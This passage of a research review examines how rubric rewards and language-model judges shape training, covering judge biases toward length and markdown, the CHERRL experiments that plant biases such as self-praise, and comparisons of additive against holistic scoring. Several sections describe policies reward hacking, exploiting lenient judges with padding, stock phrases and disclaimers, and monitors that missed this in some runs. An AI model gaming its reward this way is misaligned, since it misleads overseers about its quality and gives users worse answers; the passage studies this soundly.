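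The decline is less orderly than the main table suggests. In the workshop stories, topic jumps became more even during supervised fine-tuning and didn't change after that. The final model's style was also closer to the human style than the base model's, for both the workshop stories and StoryStar. Training seems to have moved all the model's stories toward ordinary amateur fiction, which is very different from the fiction in *The New Yorker* but not from the stories on StoryStar.

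The base model is also an odd baseline, and losing some of its variety was an improvement. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged 498 words in only 12 sentences, while the human endings averaged 875 words in 56. Nearly four fifths of the base model's sentences showed conflict, surprise or curiosity.

A bigger problem is that the base model's prompt contained only the unfinished story, while the prompts for later versions also included an instruction to continue it in the same style. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by adding the instruction to the base model's prompt. On a recalculated scale, the variation in style for *The New Yorker* fell from 3.02 to 0.70 without any training. It fell further to 0.52 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.34 after DPO. Most of the apparent loss of variation after the base stage therefore came from the prompt.

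That correction doesn't change the result for the later versions, which all had the same prompt and still became less varied between SFT and DPO. The instruction also had little effect on style in the other two sets of stories, and it didn't make topic jumps more even in any of the three sets.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each story to confirm that the topic measure depends on sentence order. When they repeated the style comparison with simple counts, such as comma frequency, the final model had 0.73 times the human variation instead of 0.52, so the narrowing remained but was milder. The emotion classifier chose the right one of four categories only 66% of the time, although such errors should make human and model stories look more alike.

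Comparisons of base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models mostly showed the same pattern. After training, topic jumps became more even and emotional charge dropped in all three families. The change in style was less consistent, and Llama's stories became more varied. The study didn't include readers, so it can't show whether they would notice or mind the flattening.

### What the last stage rewarded

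Whether this study says anything about rubrics depends on what Olmo's reinforcement learning rewarded. Li and colleagues call the stage RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suggests that a program checked every answer. That isn't quite what happened. Ettinger and colleagues list 171,950 prompts for the stage:

| Type of prompt | Number | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
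| Mathematics | 64,000 | The final answer matches the reference |
| General chat | 49,950 | A judge's overall score |
| Following precise instructions | 38,000 | The answer meets every constraint in the prompt |
| Programming | 20,000 | The code passes tests |

Another language model, Qwen3 32B, judged the answers to 29% of the prompts. It gave each answer a single holistic score from 1 to 10, using a judge prompt that mentions helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail. It had no rubric written for each question and did not add up scores for separate criteria. The prompts with precise instructions come closest to a checklist, with up to five constraints each. But those constraints come from the user's request, a program checks them, and an answer that misses one gets no reward.

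DPO didn't use a rubric reward either. In many of its pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller model. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged which answer was best. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that such pairs tend to favor longer answers, and limited the difference in length for chat prompts.

The Olmo results therefore partly support the third view, since they show that a model can become uniform and predictable without rubric rewards. Nearly all of the change in Olmo came before reinforcement learning. Rubric rewards may still have had an indirect effect, because GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 wrote many of the answers Olmo learned from. If rubric rewards had shaped either of those models, Olmo could have picked up the effects by imitation.

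The lack of change during reinforcement learning is much weaker evidence about rubrics. Most of that stage rewarded correct mathematics, working code and following precise instructions, which have little to do with writing an ending for a *New Yorker* story. The stage may also have been too short to change the model's style. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it lasted 450 steps of 64 prompts, covering about a sixth of the dataset.

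Rubric training can't have caused narrowing that was there before it began, but it can make that narrowing worse. It probably did so with the claims of compliance in *OPD Before RL*. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes at least occasionally, so a rubric reward can easily start by reinforcing templates the model learned earlier. To measure how much the rubric adds, researchers would have to train copies of the same fine-tuned model on different rewards and compare how varied their answers are before and after this training.

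## Whether the judge or the rubric is at fault

A rubric reward has two parts, the list of criteria and the judge that applies it, and either could push a policy toward rubric-shaped answers. The judge might give credit for padding, tidy headings or a vague mention of the topic, none of which the criteria ask for. Or the judge might apply every criterion correctly, but the criteria might leave out things readers care about. A better judge would fix the first problem but not the second.

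### Judges that favor length and layout

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Researchers noticed it soon after they began using language models as judges. Zheng and colleagues popularized the practice in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of test questions on which GPT-4 agreed with people about the better answer more than 80% of the time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) lists their work among the papers that pointed out the bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites Saito and colleagues (2023), among others, as finding that GPT-4 tends to favor the longer of two answers of similar quality.

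Training can pass this bias on to a policy. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes research from 2023 in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't make them more helpful. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites an analysis showing that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, also treats length as a sign of quality.

Some newer reward models favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, with correct solutions that were either concise or padded to two or three times the length. Four of the models picked the correct solution over an incorrect one more often when the correct one was concise. The fifth, an older model called DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise.

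Evaluators correct for length in two main ways. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a statistical model to the judge's choices to estimate how often a language model would win if both answers were equally long. *NoeVera* (2026) similarly estimates the rubric score each system would have received if its answers were 1,240 words long. This correction changed the scores of the paper's own system by less than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale and didn't change any ranking.

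The other method is a fixed penalty for length. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark related to HealthBench, subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI also adjusts scores on the original HealthBench for length. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, which ranks models by adjusted score, lists a result from the GPT-5.6 preview with a raw score of 55.6 and an average answer length of 1,764 characters.

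Both methods can overcorrect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes a 2024 analysis that concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, which readers may want.

Recent studies disagree about how strongly judges still favor longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026, on pairs of answers from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, which is practically zero. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with no new facts. Three of the five judges clearly preferred the padded answers.

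All five of those judges were also among the 21, so the results can be compared. The scores in the last two columns are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

| Judge | Correlation with length, MT-Bench answers | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
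| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two studies' results probably differ because MT-Bench answers vary in quality as well as length, and differences in quality can hide a judge's preference for padding. A correlation of almost exactly zero is also a little odd, because longer answers are often more complete and even a fair judge should choose them somewhat more often. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing from their single judge prompt.

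The padded pairs are closer to what happens in reinforcement learning. GRPO often compares answers of similar quality, so a modest preference for padding can decide which one ranks higher.

The last column may matter even more for formulaic answers. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, the simple markup chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

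### Whether criteria make a judge fairer

Specific criteria should leave a judge less room to reward length, but the evidence is mixed. Soumik gave judges a rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but no method in the study, including this one, lowered verbosity bias in every judge. However, these judges were still choosing between two answers and could ignore their own rubric scores.

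In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had judges grade one answer at a time against a scoring guide and found that they did not prefer longer answers. Two models answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, at three levels of reasoning effort each. One model's answers averaged about 230 characters and the other's about 520, but their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868.

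Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Lin argues that this is because an answer that covers more of the criteria is both longer and better.

Lin also found that removing the criteria from the scoring guides, but keeping the official answer, did not measurably change how well the judges agreed. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 and made agreement much worse. On these questions, having the official answer made the judges stricter and more consistent, and the criteria added little. The exam answers were far shorter than most chatbot answers, and no person graded them. Lin's length comparison also covers only judges that had the guide, so it can't show that the guide removed a bias.

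The evidence from essay scoring is similarly uncertain. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human raters' holistic marks correlated with essay length at 0.71, and the model's at 0.39. On a different set of essays, which raters scored trait by trait, the model's correlation was 0.33, somewhat higher than the human one. Both of the model's correlations are moderate, and nothing suggests that scoring traits separately made it less sensitive to length.

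Criteria don't remove other biases either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that judges using a rubric favor scores in certain positions on the list of options. Chen and colleagues cite research in which judges favored answers from their own model family even when the criteria were fully objective, and accepted up to half of the wrong ones.

Lin's explanation also means that when a rubric consists mostly of presence criteria, even a judge with no verbosity bias will tend to give longer answers higher scores. In that case, the rubric is at fault.

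### Planting a bias in the judge

Tests on finished answers can't show whether a policy would discover a judge's bias and exploit it. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases of their own. Their training environment, called CHERRL, has two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric as usual, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other looks for a single feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus if it finds one:

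$$R = J + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J$ is the rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts gaining reward from the bonus instead of from better answers.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, planting one bias in each run. The four biases favored particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. These resemble the boilerplate, claims of compliance and templates found in rubric-shaped answers.

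They defined hacking as starting when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
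| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Closings such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | No hacking | – |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counts as good if its rubric score is above 0.5. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer has it, so a ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, which means its odds were nearly twice as high in bad answers.

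In both sets of prompts, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, so such a feature spreads even before the policy has learned anything about the bonus. When a feature is more common in bad answers, their low rubric scores offset the bonus. For example, if self-praising answers score 0.3 lower on the rubric, a bonus of 0.5 puts them only 0.2 ahead.

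The explanation is plausible, but it depends on six runs. A random order would fit this well in both sets of prompts one time in 36. The odds ratio is also noisy. For the fixed format on VerInstruct, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The size of the bonus also matters. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of hacking with "feel free" from step 133 to step 70.

In the two settings without hacking, Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy almost never produced the feature by accident. Few answers to an instruction-following task end warmly, and few answers to a complex medical question have a rigid format. The researchers expect that the policy would find these biases with enough training, but they didn't train it for longer to check.

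Once a policy began exploiting a bias, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in nearly every run. The exception was the fixed format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, regardless of the size of the bonus. When asked to use this format, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for the other features. A small model may therefore pick up stock phrases much faster than a rigid template. A larger model can follow a format more easily, so it might not have this limitation.

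The planted biases also made the answers worse. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard scores barely changed in several of the hacked runs. Wang and colleagues think Arena-Hard's judge may also give higher scores to answers that use the same tricks.

Reading answers one at a time doesn't reliably catch this kind of hacking. Automated monitors that checked answers and reasoning at fixed points in training missed it in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early answers with late ones found it in all six.

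CHERRL gives good evidence that a judge's bias can produce boilerplate and self-praise by itself, because the rubrics were the same whichever bias was planted. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, since few real judges would give such a large and consistent bonus for one phrase. None of the planted biases was toward length, but longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so if the pattern holds, a policy should find such a bias early.

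### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the biases that judges already have. In both medicine and science, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts but was not used in training.

Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it mostly erred by giving too much credit. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly gave credit and 4.4% wrongly withheld it.

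Mahmoud and colleagues measured hacking by checking the policy every 25 steps and identifying the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They then calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The table also shows how much longer the answers became and how much their overall quality changed, as rated from 1 to 7 by a judge without the rubric.

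| Training judge | Field | Wrong share of new credit | Growth in length | Change in quality, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

By the end of the weak-judge run in medicine, almost two thirds of the policy's new credit came from the judge's mistakes. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, that share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

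HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge, followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, treated something as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted a related idea in place of the exact one. The third kind included giving credit just for being on the right topic, which accounted for 21.1% of all mistakes. Mistakes like these reward vague, wide-ranging answers. The strong judge made them in about the same proportions as the weak judge, but about one-seventh as often.

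Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising, while the training reward kept climbing.

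### The same judges with and without the rubric

A better judge clearly helps, but the table shows that quality fell even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with that judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

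The panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without using the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts with the same trained model.

| Quality | Untrained, medical prompts | Trained, medical prompts | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
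| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model's answers covered more but were worse in nearly every other way. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which fits a rubric made up mostly of presence criteria. As training went on, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53, while the correlation for absence criteria was zero.

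Disclaimers are the clearest sign of rubric-shaped writing in these results. The weighted share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category, yet the judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. The share for style and format criteria rose only from 54.2% to 59.9%, so the experiment offers little evidence that the policy learned a fixed layout.

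The drop in factual correctness may partly be another effect of length. The rating scale counts errors, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four. A model that writes three times as many claims will lose points even if the same fraction are wrong. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more wrong claims, but the fraction of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many criteria they met. The drop still matters, because a patient is worse off with four false statements than with one.

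### How much of the blame is left for the rubric

The four runs roughly separate the judge's share of the quality loss from the rubric's. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. The rest can't all be the rubric's fault, because the strong judge still gave some credit that the panel rejected. But the panel preferred the trained answers when it had the rubric, so correcting the judge's remaining mistakes probably wouldn't eliminate the loss.

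The judges without the rubric are language models too, and their preference for the untrained model depends partly on their instructions. Those instructions were to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable, but it works as a small rubric that favors short answers. Verbosity bias can't explain the result, though, because it would have made these judges prefer the trained model's longer answers.

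The HealthBench comparison is much closer. Excluding ties, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on about 57% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but those criteria can't explain the smaller drop in these ratings because neither the training nor the judges without a rubric used them. A more likely reason is that the trained model's answers to HealthBench prompts were shorter, averaging 3,444 characters.

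The model's HealthBench score also rose by about 10 points out of 100, a real improvement by physicians' standards. Applying HealthBench Professional's length penalty to the average lengths would remove about 4 of those points. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI set the penalty for a different benchmark, but it suggests that more than half of the improvement would remain after correcting for length.

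The panel is also an imperfect standard for evaluating the training judges. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely the panel members and both training judges agreed with medical and science experts, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored about 80, so it agreed with the experts as closely as the panel did. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two training judges therefore differ less in their agreement with the experts than in their agreement with the panel.

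Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In one test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters had marked a criterion as unmet in 23 cases, and no judge got more than 34.8% of them right. If the panel and the strong judge share such mistakes, the true rate of wrong credit is higher than 15–21%. A comparison by physicians who hadn't seen the rubric would be more convincing than one by any panel of models.

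Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of field and judge only once, because of the cost. The strong judge did better in both fields and on HealthBench, so its advantage is probably real, but another run could easily change the percentages. They also describe their findings about presence criteria as correlations. To show that the rubric causes the remaining loss of quality, they suggest adding penalties to it or changing the weights of its categories, then training again.

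## Whether the criteria or the way they are added up is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues found that their policies lost quality even with a strong judge, and they blame the rubric, because no list covers all the ways an answer can fail. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the formula that turns the judge's verdicts into one number. Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with advice nobody asked for. If the formula is the main problem, combining the same criteria another way should do less harm, and researchers can test that without rewriting the rubric.

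### The same medical criteria, scored in different ways

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts and rubrics. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and most settings had three runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the trained policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria, both written by physicians. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on 34 consensus criteria, about two of which apply to a typical prompt. The consensus criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

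Additive scoring raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness on a sample of 300 prompts had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

They then kept the criteria and changed the scoring. In one version, a language model sorted each rubric into two to five groups, and an answer got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The paper's own method, ProRubric, also uses groups, but it rewrites each one as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit.

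| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Additive, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
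| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that additive scoring lost, and holistic scoring recovered 10.7. Both also improved coverage, so the policies didn't have to give up content to become more appropriate. At 8 billion parameters, holistic scoring recovered more than half of the loss. This is good evidence that adding up the criteria causes some of the loss.

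It also falls far short of a full fix, since no reinforcement learning run in the table regained the untrained model's score of 54.1. The researchers reasonably reply that the untrained model earns its high score with conservative answers that fail most of the coverage criteria. But comparisons made without a rubric don't settle whether the better coverage was worth the lower score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in about two thirds of the pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

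### Why a fragment earns little inside a group

The grouped reward is still a weighted sum, but of groups:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight (ignoring minus signs), and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. One failure makes the whole product zero. If the policy complies with each criterion independently, with probability $p_i$, then the value of improving on criterion $i$ is

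$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and five of them, including a reminder to stay hydrated, form one group. Under additive scoring, always giving the reminder instead of never giving it adds 0.1 to a policy's average score. Under grouped scoring, the reminder counts only when the other four criteria are also met. If the policy meets each of those half the time, the reminder adds 0.5 × 0.5⁴ = 0.03. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the reminder adds 0.33. If one of the four is the key decision and the policy never gets it right, the reminder adds nothing.

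For the patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups. Recognizing an emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, possible causes 118, the expected tests 36 and clear communication 20. An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains. That answer can still earn the other 174 points, because the groups' points add up just as those of single criteria did.

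The method is less strict than its formula suggests, because the judge reads a group's text and returns one verdict without multiplying anything. Strictness doesn't seem to matter much anyway. When the judge could give each group partial credit on a four-level scale, appropriateness was 36.3, about the same as with yes-or-no verdicts. Putting the whole rubric into a single group gave an appropriateness of 36.9 but lower coverage, probably because in about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared, every answer got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them.

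The formula also predicts that a policy will concentrate on groups that are one criterion short of complete. Policies trained with it did complete those groups most often, but so did policies trained with additive scoring. The researchers point out that in all the better versions, the judge never scores a criterion by itself. The benefit may come less from the formula's incentive than from making the judge look at more of the answer before giving credit.

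### Length, weights, the KL penalty and the judge

Halving the response limit shortened the additive answers by 42% but hardly changed their appropriateness. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this result doesn't rule out that real brevity would help. With the smaller model, the three reinforcement learning settings that averaged above 45 all produced answers averaging fewer than 5,000 characters. But a policy that learned by distillation, with the rubric shown only to its teacher, averaged 4,700 characters and scored 41.7, so brevity alone isn't enough.

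The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness stayed at 25.3. This test of new weights is weaker than it looks, because tripling may have been too little. In the earlier ten-criterion example, the key decision needed nine times the weight of any other criterion before improving on it raised the score as much as adding two reminders. Fan and colleagues also kept the sum, but capped how far any one criterion could separate the scores of two answers. Used as a GRPO reward, this gave the best WritingBench score among the methods they compared.

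The KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from the starting model. At low strengths, it reduced coverage and left appropriateness below 28. At the highest strength, appropriateness recovered to 49.3. The researchers dismiss this recovery because the policy had almost stopped learning, and they are mostly right, although the policy kept a third of the coverage gain. A moderate penalty combined with ProRubric seems to give the best trade-off in the study, with appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5. With the same penalty, additive scoring reached only 27.9 and 27.7. This 20-point gap in appropriateness is stronger evidence against additive scoring than the main comparison is.

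The researchers also evaluated the models with other judges. GPT-5.6-luna gave every model much lower scores, including 33.7 for the untrained model and 14.4 for the additive policy, but ranked them in nearly the same order. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, was more lenient. It scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training, 69.8 after additive training and 77.8 after training with holistic scoring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more reliable than Doubao-lite, because its agreement with physicians on these criteria was 0.62, close to the 0.65 of an average physician.

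The training judge was Doubao-mini throughout. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a stronger training judge removed more than half of the quality loss in medicine, and it might do the same here. Before training, Doubao-lite passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria. After additive training, this rose to about 45%, which suggests that the policy learned to exploit a lenient family of judges. Some of the fault that the paper attributes to summing the criteria may instead lie with a judge that passes individual criteria too easily.

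The most surprising comparison involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and coverage matched ProRubric's, but the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 5.7 points. Rubrics seem to work quite well for picking one answer out of six, but much worse as a target for 300 steps of optimization. The example answers may also be better than anything a 4-billion-parameter model writes unaided, which would help regardless of the rubric.

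### Changing the criteria also helps

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* states in its abstract that "the medical criteria are not to blame", but one of its experiments suggests otherwise. In that experiment, the researchers added the general criterion from their edit test to every rubric and trained policies on the expanded rubrics. The criterion covers whether an answer stays in scope and suits the person asking. The table shows how appropriate the policies' answers were after training.

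| | Additive scoring | Holistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 44.1 |

Holistic scoring recovers about ten points with or without the new criterion, and the new criterion recovers about eight under either scoring method, so the two effects barely overlap. Together they recover nearly two thirds of the loss, but neither accounts for the last ten points.

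The researchers leave this criterion out of ProRubric because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is fair when evaluating a method, since including it would mean training on the test. But the effect of adding the criterion supports Mahmoud and colleagues' diagnosis. The rubrics had around 30 criteria each and still left out something physicians cared about, and adding it helped even though the verdicts were still summed. It also helped even though the training judge was poor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of cases in which that judge had marked the untrained model's answers as failing the new criterion, and found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

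*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* arrives at a similar division of blame. Its method, GEAR, has a language model map which criteria depend on which, then discounts the score of any criterion whose prerequisites are missing, such as the explanation of a scan that the answer never recommends:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

The judge's score for criterion $i$ is $p_i$, the product runs over its prerequisites, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit the criterion keeps when prerequisite $j$ is missing. This share is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion applies only when the other holds. If the explanation of the scan scores 0.9, the recommendation scores 0.1, and the explanation depends strongly on the recommendation, the explanation counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25.

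Averaged over two models and three benchmarks in health, writing and law, the plain sum scored 66.5 and GEAR scored 73.3. Writing the prerequisites into the text of each criterion and then adding the verdicts as usual scored 70.2, so better wording alone produced more than half of the improvement.

Withholding all credit whenever a prerequisite fails (hard gating) scored 64.0 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 66.4 for the plain sum. The researchers suspect that hard rules discard deserved credit when the judge makes mistakes. This result is compatible with the success of grouping, in which the judge reads the criteria together and gives one verdict. Under hard gating, the criteria get separate verdicts, and a wrong one can cancel the credit from others that were right.

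All three benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so these gains reflect coverage more than appropriateness. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the plain sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they too were judging how well the answers matched the rubric.

### Sums and single scores in other training runs

Other teams had compared additive and holistic scoring before anyone measured appropriateness this way. For the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods, using rubrics from two models.

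| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Additive, o3-mini's rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Additive, GPT-4o's rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Holistic, o3-mini's rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Holistic, GPT-4o's rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 |

With o3-mini's rubrics, adding up the verdicts removed nearly all the advantage of having a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that letting a judge balance the criteria for each prompt works better than using fixed weights. The GPQA differences are less certain, because scores from repeated tests of the same model varied by two to five points.

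NAVER, a South Korean internet company, ran a larger and more recent comparison for its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), training a 31-billion-parameter medical model for 200 steps with each kind of scoring. Additive scoring produced the higher raw score on HealthBench Hard, 56.2 to 50.5, but the lower score after adjustment for length, 3.8 to 31.9. The 52-point deduction for additive scoring would correspond to answers of nearly 20,000 characters under OpenAI's penalty. On HealthBench Professional, additive scoring also produced the higher score before the adjustment, 68.3 to 64.1, and the lower score after it, 44.6 to 53.5.

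During training, answers rewarded with additive scoring grew to about twice the length of those rewarded with holistic scoring, and met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9%. The team attributes this to a judge who gives one overall score eventually no longer raising it, while a sum still rises with each additional criterion met. This fits well with the argument about giving each criterion a fixed reward. The adjusted scores are weaker evidence that the extra text was bad, because the formula deducts points for length whatever the text contains, and the team ran most configurations only once. The team chose holistic scoring for that stage, then returned to a weighted sum for a short final stage in which a model rewrote the rubrics to suit the policy's latest answers.

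When the criteria come from the user's own request, rewarding only answers that meet all of them can work best. He et al. compared three rewards for instruction following. The model scored 58.1 on AdvancedIF with this all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with an even mixture of the two. The benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion, so it favors the all-or-nothing reward. Still, someone who asks for five hikes in order of length probably wants both the number and the order to be right, whereas nobody needs an answer about a car accident to meet all 32 of its criteria.

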